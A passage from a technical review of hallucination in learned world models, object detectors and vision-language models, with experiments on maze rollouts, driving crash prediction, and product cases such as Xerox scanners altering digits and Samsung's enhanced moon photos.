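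The ready-made tokenizers also differ in design from Hansen and Wang's encoder, so it is hard to attribute the result to training data alone. Each of the encoder's 64 codes can use information from the whole frame. Many image tokenizers instead use a grid of codes, each tied to one part of the image. Zhang and colleagues' single-image experiments suggest that this kind of local processing makes copying easier to learn. Training Hansen and Wang's design on the larger datasets would show how much of the gap is due to data.

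PSNR also can't show what the tokenizer drew. A blur, a scrambled picture and a sharp picture of the wrong maze could all score 17 decibels, so the low score shows that the reconstructions were badly wrong, but not that they were substitutions.

### Retraining as a causal test

Retraining the same model gives a cleaner comparison because the design stays fixed. Hansen and Wang collected 50 recordings for each of the ten unseen tasks and ten of the old ones, then trained the model further on them. When they retrained only the dynamics model on recordings of random actions, the rollout score on the unseen tasks was −11.29 decibels, meaning the squared error was more than 13 times that of repeating the last frame. When they also retrained the tokenizer on the same recordings, the score rose to +2.66 decibels, meaning the squared error was a little over half that of repeating the last frame.

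Both runs used the same data, so retraining the tokenizer caused the improvement. Part of that improvement follows from how the score works. The fixed tokenizer reconstructed real frames from these tasks at only 17.21 decibels, and a prediction rendered by the same decoder can hardly score higher, so even a perfect dynamics model would have scored badly. The retrained dynamics model had learned something, since its action ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.73, but the decoder couldn't render the result properly. No run retrained only the tokenizer, so the study can't show how well the old dynamics model would have done with better codes.

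The next table gives the results on the unseen tasks after retraining both parts. The planning score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the agent did the tasks. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

| Recordings used for retraining | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout score (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
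| Curiosity | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.91 | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Training on recordings in which the agent did nothing was enough to double the reconstruction score. Exposure to the new scenery apparently mattered more than exposure to varied behaviour in it. This is good evidence that the tokenizer misperceived the scenes because its training data lacked them. The researchers tested the retrained tokenizer on the tasks they had just added, so the result doesn't show that it could reconstruct another new maze.

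In the "curiosity" run, the model helped choose which data to collect by predicting the outcomes of many possible action sequences. The agent then carried out the sequences with the highest warning signal for hallucination. The resulting recordings led to a planning score about 90 per cent as high as the score from expert or human recordings.

More accurate reconstruction did not always improve planning. Retraining on random actions raised the reconstruction score by more than 18 decibels but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang point out that random actions may not reach the situations that matter for a task. The planner's design may also contribute. The planner starts its search from actions suggested by a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, and those suggestions would be poor if the policy had learned from random or idle agents.

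The planning scores are also rough, since each is based on 30 attempts, three per task. Before retraining, the agent scored 0.256 on the ten seen tasks, where the reconstructions were nearly perfect, and 0.276 on the unseen ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that the bad reconstructions ruined planning altogether. An agent may do reasonably well in some tasks if it can locate itself and its goal, even when the scenery around it is wrong.

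### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that a program can calculate while the model runs, without knowing the true future.

The *tokenizer residual* tests whether a predicted code ẑ survives a round trip through the decoder and encoder:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

*Flow instability* measures how much the predicted frame changes between the later denoising steps, which is similar to the idea behind Aithal and colleagues' detector. *Seed variance* measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. The researchers divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes would otherwise raise all three.

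On 9,000 sequences that the model had not trained on, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout score, where −1 would mean that a higher signal always went with a worse prediction. But all the sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the correlation measures how well the signals rank errors in familiar tasks rather than in unseen mazes.

The tokenizer residual can miss a substitution. In the two-cell world, an encoder that records the average brightness gives the scene (4, 0) the code 2. The decoder draws (2, 2), which the encoder again turns into 2, so the residual is zero even though the picture contains an object that isn't there. Hansen and Wang expect a corrupted layout to produce a large residual. That should hold only if the decoded picture is unfamiliar to the tokenizer, so a clean picture of a familiar maze should pass the test.

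The average residual was 1.13 on the ten seen tasks and 3.77 on the unseen ones. The gap would probably be smaller if the model had usually produced clean, familiar scenes for the unseen tasks, so many of its outputs may have been distorted or mixed. This evidence is indirect, because the residual uses codes from the dynamics model and also depends on how much each scene moves. The residual also didn't always fall when predictions improved. When the researchers retrained only the dynamics model on random actions, the predictions improved slightly but the residual rose to 4.17.

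Comparing the camera frame with its reconstruction is a more direct check for perceptual hallucination. A drop from 38 to 17 decibels on the unseen tasks would be easy to notice.

An outside test of the released model gave a lower correlation. RSI-Bench's *Label-Free Hallucination Prediction for a Pretrained World Model* has AI agents design a better warning signal. On 300 sequences from 12 tasks, a version of seed variance with two starting points reached a correlation of 0.571 in absolute value. Fewer starting points and different sequences could explain the difference, and the benchmark names no authors, so this is weak evidence against the original figure. The best submission reached 0.858 by having the model predict part of the video it had already received and comparing that prediction with the real frames.

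*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate network to detect false scenes generated by a robot world model. It creates the training examples by comparing generated clips with real recordings of the same actions, scoring image features, depth, motion and picture quality. Such a detector can learn from false scenes that look normal if the training recordings include them, though the picture-quality score would contribute little in those cases.

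### How far coverage explains the errors

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination at all three stages is mainly a problem of *coverage*, meaning how fully the training data sample the situations a model will meet. The retraining experiments strongly support this for perception in new tasks. The evidence is weaker for differences among the 200 tasks the model had trained on.

The experiments tested how well various measures separate tasks on which the model fails from tasks on which it succeeds. Each measure is scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed task above a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

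| Measure | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The number of training frames predicted failure barely better than chance. This doesn't refute the coverage claim, because a thousand almost identical frames cover very little. Distance to the nearest training examples measures unfamiliarity better, and it did predict failure, but not as well as the warning signals. The researchers also mapped the tokenizer residual for four tasks and found the highest values around the edges of the region that the training data covered.

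Scene motion predicted divergence about as well as the tokenizer residual did, although it has no obvious connection with coverage. This may be because divergence is judged against repeating the last frame, which is an excellent prediction when almost nothing moves. In a still scene, even a small error can therefore make the model "divergent". Dividing a warning signal by scene motion also raises the signal for still scenes, so some of the agreement between the signals and the rollout score may come from motion rather than from missing data. The signals had a clearer advantage over motion for ignored actions.

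Hansen and Wang also continued training while sampling every task, rather than every frame, equally often. This can make better use of rare scenes without adding new ones, such as a maze missing from the data. On new recordings from the 200 training tasks, the reconstruction score rose by 0.44 decibels and the rollout score by 0.88. On the unseen tasks, the reconstruction score fell from 17.34 to 17.12. A measure meant to reflect how different two images look to people improved from 0.389 to 0.348, still far from the 0.010 that Wan 2.1 achieved.

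### Is the output the nearest known scene?

Hansen and Wang present the maze as an example. They did not measure how often the walls came from a training layout, or how often that layout was the closest one. Their measure of distance to the nearest training examples predicts whether the model will fail, but they did not use it to identify what the decoder drew.

The maze shows stronger substitution than the ellipses in the walnut, because a whole set of walls comes from one known layout. But one example can't show whether the model produced that layout because it was similar to the unseen maze or because it was common in the training data.

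Hansen and Wang (2026), in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, released the models needed for a proper test: the original, the resampled one, and a version retrained on all 210 tasks. The original suits the test best because the retrained version has already learned the ten new tasks. A researcher could rank the training mazes by their similarity to each new maze before looking at what the model draws. Repeating this with extra copies of one maze in the training data would show how frequency affects what the model draws.

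The closest follow-up, *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), studied another world model on two navigation tasks, one with a wall and one with a maze. It defines a hallucination as a predicted state that the agent could not have reached, such as a position beyond a wall. By the 17th step of one long prediction, the imagined agent had drifted to a part of the maze that the actual agent never visited. The study did not compare familiar and unfamiliar layouts, so its results neither confirm nor refute the claim about the nearest scene.

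Alrasheed and colleagues' detector learns what real next states look like and measures how far a prediction is from them. It separated larger errors from smaller ones with an AUROC of 0.801 on the wall task and 0.691 on the maze. They acknowledge that it may fail when errors stay close to valid states. A well-drawn but wrong set of walls could be such an error.

### Invented hands, objects and successes

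Hansen and Wang caution that their findings may not apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots. Their data include dozens of arcade games, but they describe misplaced walls and a misplaced ball, not invented characters. Studies of robot world models come closer to documenting non-existent agents.

In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) examined 761 videos of robot tasks from five generators. In 95 of them, about one in eight, a human hand or a different robot arm performed the task. A generator trained on many more examples of human hands than of a particular type of robot might well make this change. It might also add a hand because the robot was out of view at the start and the generator lacked information about it. Yang and colleagues excluded these videos from their test of whether robots keep their shape, and did not investigate why the hands and arms appeared.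 Their annotators marked objects that appeared from nowhere, duplicated or vanished as a separate type of error.

Other failures don't look like anything familiar. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), the scene is usually stable until the robot touches an object. The effects of contact are hard to predict, and the object may then fall apart or turn into an unrecognisable shape.

A familiar event can also replace an unfamiliar one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, note that recordings of robots mostly show successful attempts, and that world models trained on them tend to predict success even when the robot's movement should lead to failure. For example, the gripper misses a cup, but the predicted video shows the cup rising with it. All the objects in the video are real, but the outcome is false. A planner that relied on such a model would overrate careless movements.

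To test for this, the researchers altered recorded movements to create 160 new cases across 54 tasks, and three people checked the predicted videos. For four earlier models, between 7.5 and 54.4 per cent of the videos had faults in how the robot and objects interacted. The researchers' own model had such faults in 77 of the 160 videos before extra training and in 10 afterwards. These figures include every kind of interaction fault, such as objects left hanging in the air, so they don't measure how often a model's video showed a success that would not have happened.

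The extra training used no new recordings of failed attempts. Li and colleagues trained a second network on generated videos in which people had marked the faults, then rewarded the world model for predictions that this network rated as sound. The altered movements widened the range of situations in the model's training, so the result is consistent with the coverage explanation. But it also shows that feedback on a model's own mistakes can replace some of the missing data. On the original recorded movements, the extra training raised the model's PSNR only from 22.66 to 23.06 decibels, so a test of picture quality on familiar actions would hardly have revealed the problem.

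## Driving experiments: invented road users and missing collisions

Driving recordings have a similar bias towards success. Almost all of them end without a crash, so a world model trained on them may predict a safe outcome even when a crash is about to happen. This is one of three errors involving road users that studies of driving report:

- The model reports a road user where there is nothing, such as a pedestrian on an empty road.
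- The model gives a real object the wrong known class, as when it labels the horse "pedestrian".
- The model replaces a real danger with a familiar safe outcome. For example, the cart rolls into the car's path, but the predicted video shows it stopping at the kerb.

Mislabeling a rare object and showing a safe outcome in place of a collision both resemble substitution, because something familiar replaces something rare. A pedestrian invented on an empty road may have a different cause, such as sensor noise. Published counts often mix the two kinds of error, because a horse labeled as a pedestrian counts as both a false pedestrian and a missed horse.

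### Unfamiliar objects with familiar labels

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, studied this kind of mislabelling in several detectors, including the fast YOLO family. They use "hallucination" for a confident but false detection triggered by an unfamiliar input. The usual test runs a detector on images that supposedly contain none of its known classes and counts every box it draws as an error unless a separate filter marks the box as unfamiliar.

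The test images were unreliable because about 13 per cent of the objects that detectors found in them belonged to known classes, including ordinary cars. If an image contains n such objects and the detector finds each with probability α, the test will count an average of αn correct boxes as errors. With three cars and a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, that is 2.7 false errors, and a detector that found the cars more reliably would be charged with more.

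The images used to set the filter had the opposite fault, because some contained unfamiliar animals, such as camels and penguins. Developers usually choose a threshold that lets through 95 per cent of the boxes on familiar images. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes, three of them around camels. The filter can reject five, so if it rightly rejects the camels, it can reject only two others. The threshold therefore has to be looser than it would be with images of only familiar objects, and more unfamiliar objects will pass the filter later.

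Wu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods worked better than their published scores indicate. But correcting the test does not remove the underlying error, so they also retrained the detectors. They built a set of objects that broadly resembled the known classes but differed in detail, and trained the detectors to treat them as background. A vehicle detector, for example, might be trained on horse-drawn carts. This training lowers the detector's *objectness* score, its estimate that a region contains something it should report.

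Retraining a YOLO model reduced its hallucinations by 91 per cent on BDD-100K, a driving dataset. Retraining also worked for two other types of detector, and for unfamiliar objects that looked much less like the known classes. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported an 88 per cent reduction on the same dataset, but for a retrained detector combined with a filter, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

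A detector that returned no boxes would have a perfect score in this test, so the reduction does not mean that the detectors recognised the unfamiliar objects. If retraining teaches a detector to treat the cart as background, the false van disappears, but so does the only sign that something is blocking the lane. Omissions were already common in Montoya and colleagues' tests. A filter that keeps the box and marks it "unfamiliar" would be more useful to a planner.

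The error resembles substitution because the detector assigns a known class to an unfamiliar object, although it doesn't generate an image. The success of retraining also fits the coverage explanation. Ordinary training gives a detector few examples of objects that resemble vans but aren't, so the region it assigns to "van" can extend far beyond real vans. Adding such examples shrinks that region, which could explain why the retrained detectors also rejected objects that looked nothing like a van.

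### Road users named by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and answers in text. It has no fixed list of classes, so it could name the horse and cart correctly. Researchers in Gothenburg have tested whether such models also name things that aren't there.

The driving experiments used footage from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in the United States, and PREPER CITY, recorded in Sweden. *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* tested GPT-4V and LLaVA, an open model, on finding pedestrians. Both models could describe traffic in detail but had difficulty locating objects. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, then compared GPT-4o, LLaVA and Llama3. Caption quality did not differ significantly between the datasets, but the models did better in daylight than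 at dawn, dusk or night. Since darkness also hides detail, the lighting result doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors.

*BetterCheck*, a later study by Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), used 500 Waymo images from 20 drives in varied weather and light. Each model described each image three times in short sentences such as "There are cars." People checked the sentences against the images and Waymo's labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

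| Model | Correct sentences | Captions with no false sentence | Recall against Waymo's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.1% | 78.0% |
| MiniCPM-V | 94.8% | 88.0% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA | 85.6% | 71.9% | 56.4% |

LLaVA often added fire hydrants and parking meters to its captions. Both are common on American streets, so the model may have been describing what such a street usually contains. It also seems to have repeated its false objects fairly consistently. When the researchers had LLaVA compare its sentences with its other captions of the same image, it accepted 75 per cent of its false sentences as supported, whereas random mistakes should differ more from one caption to the next. But LLaVA checked leniently and also accepted 89 per cent of its true sentences, so the test can't show exactly how often the same false object returned.

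None of the three models produced a false positive for road users when checked against Waymo's labels. The researchers say this was expected, because the labels are accurate and no model could find a pedestrian that people had missed. That reasoning is weak, because accurate labels would expose an invented pedestrian. The format of the captions may explain the result better. "There are people" is false only if the image contains nobody, so a model could add a pedestrian to a busy street and the caption would still be true.

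The newest test, reported in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026), counted individual road users in 1,000 daytime images from Boston in nuScenes, another driving dataset. Three models had to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian on the road, plus every traffic light whose colour was visible. Two people made the reference lists by the same rules.

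| Model | Objects not on the reference list | Objects missed | Images with a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 1,418 | 2,862 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 2,123 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 252 | 1,591 | 28.7% |

These results are direct evidence of false reports, but the first column counts more than invented road users. Calling a truck a bus counts as one added object and one missed object. Counting four cars instead of three also adds an object, as does naming a real pedestrian on the pavement, whom the rules exclude. GPT-4o therefore probably invented fewer road users than its figure of 154.

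The study's overall "hallucination rate" is even broader. For each image it is

(extra objects + missed objects) / (all objects on either list)

If the street contains two cars and a truck, and the model reports two cars and a bus, the rate is 2 / 4, or 50 per cent. The average rate was 73 per cent for LLaVA, 51 per cent for GPT-4o and 41 per cent for GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5-preview had the lowest rate because it missed fewer objects, although it added more than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o missed about 14 objects for every one it added.

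The test used routine images, so it does not show that unfamiliar scenes lead models to invent road users. The researchers call for further work on out-of-distribution objects. The tested models are old for 2026, and a newer one might do much better. To test whether models replace unfamiliar objects with familiar ones, an experimenter would need to compare ordinary streets with streets that contain something rare, such as the horse and cart, and count misnamed objects separately from invented ones.

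### How false objects reach the planner

In many self-driving systems, the detector sends the planner a list of boxes instead of the camera image. Each box has a position, size, heading, speed and class. The planner combines the list with a map to choose a path. If the detector labels a horse as a pedestrian, the planner can't correct the mistake from the image. It will plan for a person's likely movements and may leave too little room for a cart the horse is pulling.

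Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, built a generative model to study how such mistakes affect a planner. They ran a detector on scenes with known contents, then trained their model to produce the boxes the detector might have returned. The model begins with one slot for each real object, which it can move, relabel or remove. It also has spare slots for objects that aren't there. A hidden variable represents the pattern of errors, so the probability of a particular set of boxes is the sum, over all error patterns, of

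(probability of the boxes given the scene and error pattern) × (probability of the error pattern given the scene)

This allows errors to depend on the whole scene. For example, one vehicle may hide another, or the detector may misplace a group of vehicles together. Camera-based detectors also tend to report one vehicle several times at different distances along the same line of sight. An ordinary van in front of the car can therefore cause the detector to report an extra van that isn't there, even when nothing in the input is unfamiliar.

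The researchers then searched for plausible error patterns that would make a planner trained to imitate recorded driving plan a path into a collision. The errors they found raised its collision rate by up to 85 per cent, for example from 2 collisions per 100 scenes to 3.7. Because they were looking for harmful errors, this figure reflects bad cases rather than the usual effect of the detector's mistakes.

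In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues consider missed road users more dangerous than invented ones, which they expect to cause unnecessary slowing. That seems right for a car that brakes on an empty road. But in traffic, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a planner that steers around an invented van may move into the path of a real car.

A generative camera model could cause the same problem by adding a person to the picture before it reaches the detector. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had several models generate driving scenes and sorted the faults into categories. All their driving scenes started from nuScenes, so their results can't show whether models invent vehicles or pedestrians more often on unfamiliar streets. Testing this for camera, lidar or radar models would require counting invented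 vehicles and pedestrians the same way in familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

Someone might deliberately deceive a model by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto a road, or by sending a sensor a false signal that resembles one. The model would then report a pedestrian who is not there. This differs from the mislabelling described above because the input imitates a pattern the model already knows. Wu and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit that mislabelling by using unfamiliar objects to cause false detections.

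### Accidents with safe endings

World models can also mislead a planner by representing the present street correctly but predicting the next few seconds incorrectly. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison attribute one such error to a lack of crashes in the training data. Crashes are rare, and the people who record driving data usually brake or steer away in time, so even recordings of dangerous moments nearly always end safely. The researchers call this *survivorship bias*.

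One experiment tested Vista and GEM, two world models that generate driving video, on 100 real accidents from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam recordings. Each prediction started about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the crash. The models received one camera frame and the recorded path of the car carrying the camera, but no information about how other road users would move. People who did not know which model had made each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

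Vista and GEM predicted few of the crashes from any starting point, though they did somewhat better when they started closer to the impact. Starting half a second before the impact, Vista's videos showed a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM's in 12. A new model, trained on both accident recordings and routine driving, showed a collision in 86.

The researchers sorted the missing collisions at half a second into four groups:

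- The camera car departs from the path it was given, for example by stopping.
- The vehicles move at similar speeds so that the gap never closes, or the video freezes or deteriorates.
- The other road user changes speed or direction.
- The other road user disappears.

The first two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In one real accident, a van crossed the camera car's path and hit it from the side. In Vista's video the van vanished, and in GEM's the camera car stopped. In another accident, the camera car ran into the vehicle ahead. Vista kept the gap between them constant, while GEM made the vehicle ahead accelerate away.

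A car that stops despite being given a path through the collision resembles Hansen and Wang's action-marginalised hallucination, because the model predicts a plausible future while ignoring the action. Braking cars and constant gaps are also common in routine driving, so these examples support the idea that a common outcome replaces a rare one, which would be a substitution over time. The frozen and deteriorating videos are weaker evidence because they avoid a collision without showing a familiar safe ending. The paper groups them with the vehicles that keep a constant gap.

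Frequency may matter more here than nearness. Half a second before impact, a crash can look much like a narrow escape. If the training data contain thousands of escapes and almost no crashes, a model that weights the two by frequency will usually predict an escape, even though a collision is also possible.

### What the accident recordings changed

The new model learned from 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 routine clips from MM-AU, plus 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes. The researchers repeated clips with turns to balance the data, after which crashes made up 41 per cent of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to errors near other road users, using

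weight = 1 + box weight

where the box weight is higher in parts of the image affected by a road user's bounding box. Without this change, a large area of sky or road could contribute more to the training score than a small pedestrian moving into danger.

The jump from 9 or 12 predicted collisions to 86 can't be attributed to the accident recordings alone, because the new model also had a different training score and had learned from MM-AU's style of footage. A fairer test would train the same model with the same score but replace the crash clips with routine clips from MM-AU. The researchers tested a version without the extra weight, but they measured how closely generated road users followed prescribed movements, not how often the model predicted an accident.

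The recorded path may also have given the models clues to some of the crashes. They received the camera car's position at four later moments in a clip that apparently lasts about four seconds. In the half-second test, the earliest of those positions would come about 0.8 seconds into the clip, after the impact. A sudden stop or sideways movement could then indicate a crash to a model trained on crashes. The researchers smoothed the estimated paths, which would weaken such clues but might not remove them.

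Training on so many crashes could also make a model predict them in routine driving. On 50 routine MM-AU clips, the new model predicted a false collision in four (8 per cent), compared with one each (2 per cent) for Vista and GEM. On 100 routine nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1 per cent. The new model evidently did not simply associate dashcam footage with crashes, although a difference in the supplied paths could again partly explain the contrast with the accident clips.

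Even a false-collision rate of 1 per cent could be too high for continuous use. If one clip in 10,000 led to a real crash, a model with that rate would predict about 100 false crashes for every real one. This problem would not show up in measures of video realism. The new model matched or beat Vista and GEM on those measures in routine driving. Vista and GEM could produce realistic video while missing most of the accidents.

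### Choosing between possible paths

Tests of action selection avoid the problem with the recorded paths, because a planned path contains no trace of a future crash. For each path, the researchers generated a video and calculated

score = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

Here S is a penalty for coming too close to another road user, T measures how long the car keeps a safe distance, P measures suitable progress and C measures comfort. All four range from 0 to 1. If the car comes within about half a metre of a road user after t seconds, S is 0.5 × t / 4. After one second, for example, S is 0.125, and the path cannot score more than that. If the world model moves the road user out of the way, S stays at 1 and a dangerous path can get the highest score.

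The researchers applied this score to 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving systems proposed different paths, and only one path succeeded. The paths chosen using Vista's videos had an average benchmark score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the new model and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. Choosing at random would have scored between about 0.48 and 0.58, so Vista's predictions were of some use.

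The researchers also recorded six trials with a van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart. A human drove the van, and the models later chose between continuing and braking at 60 moments from the recordings. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista chose correctly all 30 times and the new model 27 times, choosing to brake too early in the other three cases. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model chose to brake all 30 times, but Vista did so only nine times.

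In one example, Vista's video kept the dummy at a nearly constant distance, even though the van was supposed to continue towards it. In another crossing, the scores with Vista were 0.752 for continuing and 0.588 for braking, so the system chose to continue. With the new model, the scores were 0.065 and 0.979, which favoured braking. Neither model had trained on the van's recordings, so this is better evidence than another test on MM-AU. But the trials took place on one route at low speed, and the 30 decisions came from only six crossings, so they were not all independent. The new model also took about 23 seconds to generate each 25-frame video, which is too slow to control the van in real time.

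## Case reports from products in use

People who find false content in a product's output usually do not know what data the product was trained on or exactly how it works. The best-explained case involves office scanners that contain no learned model.

### Scanners that changed digits

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan in July 2013. The plan had each room's floor area printed in a box. In the scan, three of the areas were wrong, although the digits were sharp and neatly placed. The errors were noticed because the scan listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14. One Xerox machine made the same errors every time, while another produced different wrong numbers on three successive scans.

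In a cost table, 65 had become 85. The error stood out because the costs should have been in ascending order. Kriesel then scanned a page of digits in 7-point Arial, and many sixes came out as eights. The false eights had the dent on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks, so the machine had replaced whole digits rather than smudged them. He had turned off text recognition, so the machine was not misreading the digits and retyping them.

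The cause was *pattern matching*, a way of making files smaller that the scanners' file format, JBIG2, allows. The software cuts a page into small pieces, such as single characters, and groups the pieces that look alike. It then saves one piece from each group and uses it in place of the others.

Suppose a 6 and an 8 differ in 5 of the 150 pixels they occupy. Software that groups pieces differing in up to 4 pixels keeps both digits, but with a limit of 6 pixels it may save only the 8 and put it in both places. Small print makes this more likely, because a 7-point digit is only about 14 pixels tall at 200 dots per inch. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each original piece and its replacement, which restores the 6. Kriesel had no access to Xerox's software, but he concluded that it omitted this step.

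Xerox's support staff at first knew nothing of the problem. On 7 August Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, wrote in *Update on Scanning Issue* that substitution would not occur at the factory settings. He also confirmed that the company had known it could happen in the "normal" mode, which made the smallest files, and had warned of it in the manuals. Kriesel then reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* that the "higher" mode also produced wrong numbers at 300 dots per inch. On 11 August Dastin acknowledged that a software bug allowed substitution even at the factory and highest-quality settings.

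Xerox and Kriesel continued to disagree about which documents were at risk. In a question-and-answer sheet, Xerox (2013) linked the errors to "stress documents" with small fonts, stray pixels or hard-to-read text, and called them unlikely in normal office use. Kriesel maintained that the machines also replaced small characters that were perfectly legible on paper.

He tested Xerox's patch before its release and found that it removed pattern matching completely, which also stopped the substitutions. The originals, the altered scans and the effect of the patch together show that pattern matching replaced the digits.

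But the scanner's error was not substitution in the full sense, because a 6 is a familiar input. The scanner also built its list of symbols from the page itself, whereas a codebook tokenizer learns its list in training. And the scanner may not have chosen the nearest pattern. Sixes near the false eights on the page came out correctly, so the scanner seems to have had better matches available than an 8. It may have accepted the first saved piece that was similar enough.

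### Craters on a blurred moon

In March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether Samsung phones add detail to photographs of the moon. MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) describes the test. The user shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until the surface markings had almost gone, and displayed it on a monitor. The user then photographed the monitor from a distance with a Galaxy phone, and the photo showed much more detail than the picture on the screen. Phones can recover real detail by combining several frames, but every frame here showed the same blurred picture.

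In one variation, the user covered part of the blurred moon with a small grey square, and the phone drew lunar detail on the square, according to Android Authority's *Daily Authority* (2023). In the other, the user put a full moon and a half moon on the screen together. HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* reports that the full moon gained detail and the half moon stayed blurred.

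Other people had trouble reproducing the result. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* describes failed attempts by its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues. Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations* reports two more failures, while PhoneArena's *Concluded* describes one failure and one success.

| Who repeated the test | Zoom | Result |
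|---|---|---|
| Laptop Mag | Not stated | At best slightly less blurred |
| Tom's Guide | 30x | Blurred |
| Tom's Guide | 100x | Blurred |
| PhoneArena | 20x | Worse than the picture on the screen |
| PhoneArena | About 50x, from farther away | Detailed moon with craters |

PhoneArena reproduced the effect, so the evidence for it does not rest on one anonymous post. Zoom alone cannot explain the failures, since Tom's Guide got a blurred moon at both 30x and 100x. Differences in software version, distance from the monitor or lighting may explain them.

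Samsung told Tom's Guide that its Scene Optimizer recognises the moon, combines several shots and then uses AI to enhance detail and colour. It denied laying another image over the photograph and said users could turn the enhancement off. In a longer explanation, Samsung (2023) says the enhancement engine is based on deep learning and that the company is working to reduce confusion between the real moon and a picture of one.

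The two-moon test, which HotHardware took as evidence of an overlay, would give the same result if a network enhanced only the area it recognised as the moon. A network can also learn to draw craters without storing any particular photograph of them.

The two successful tests show hallucination, because the phone drew craters that were not on the monitor. They are weaker evidence of substitution, because a blurred moon is still a familiar object, only with its detail missing. When someone photographs the real moon, the added craters may be in the right places, because the same side of the moon always faces the Earth.

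The grey square is closer to substitution, because the phone drew a familiar surface over something that did not belong there. But a grey patch on a blurred moon could look like a smooth part of the lunar surface, and the result comes from one person. A fairer test would be to photograph a sharp image of the moon with its craters in the wrong places, once with the Scene Optimizer on and once with it off.

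The phone also enhances only what it recognises as the moon. Samsung says it does not recognise a moon obscured by clouds, and in the two-moon test the phone left the half moon unchanged. A developer can therefore confine a strong prior to one subject, though the phone would also apply that prior to anything it mistook for the subject.

### Zoom that fills in what the lens missed

Newer phones use generative models on many more subjects. Google says in *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* that the phone runs a diffusion model on its own chip. The model starts from the shapes and colours in a distant shot and fills in the missing information. According to Android Authority, the 100x picture starts from a 5x lens. It uses one-twentieth of the lens's view in each direction, or 0.25 per cent of its area, so the model has very little detail to work from.

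Android Authority field-tested the phone's zoom in *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025). In a photograph of a hotel in Phoenix, the phone roughly preserved the shape and colour of a stain on the wall. A model that always replaced irregular details with typical ones might have drawn a clean wall. In another picture, processing warped the Pepsi logo on a distant billboard, which had looked roughly right beforehand.

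Substitution does not explain the warped logo well. Pepsi's logo is so common that Google's training images probably included it, and a model that returned known patterns should have drawn it properly. Instead, the phone turned a familiar design into an unfamiliar one. Another user photographed a shelf of video games in a shop, and PhoneArena reports that the 100x version contained text unrelated to the words on the boxes. That is hallucination, but nobody has shown that the new text resembled anything in the training data.

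Other reviewers found fewer problems. Droid Life described most of its samples as cleaned up rather than invented. Android Central's *Google Pixel 11 Pro camera review* compared two Pixels with a phone from Honor and found the added detail mostly believable, as long as the user did not zoom in too far. Only a close-up of the same object could show whether that detail was accurate.

Google says the model its phones use extrapolates details "that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture", and its *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks. In the field test, Google Photos marked the processed pictures with an icon and recorded the use of AI in their metadata. Google has extended the zoom to 120x on the Pixel 11 Pro and describes the process as rebuilding the image with new pixels.

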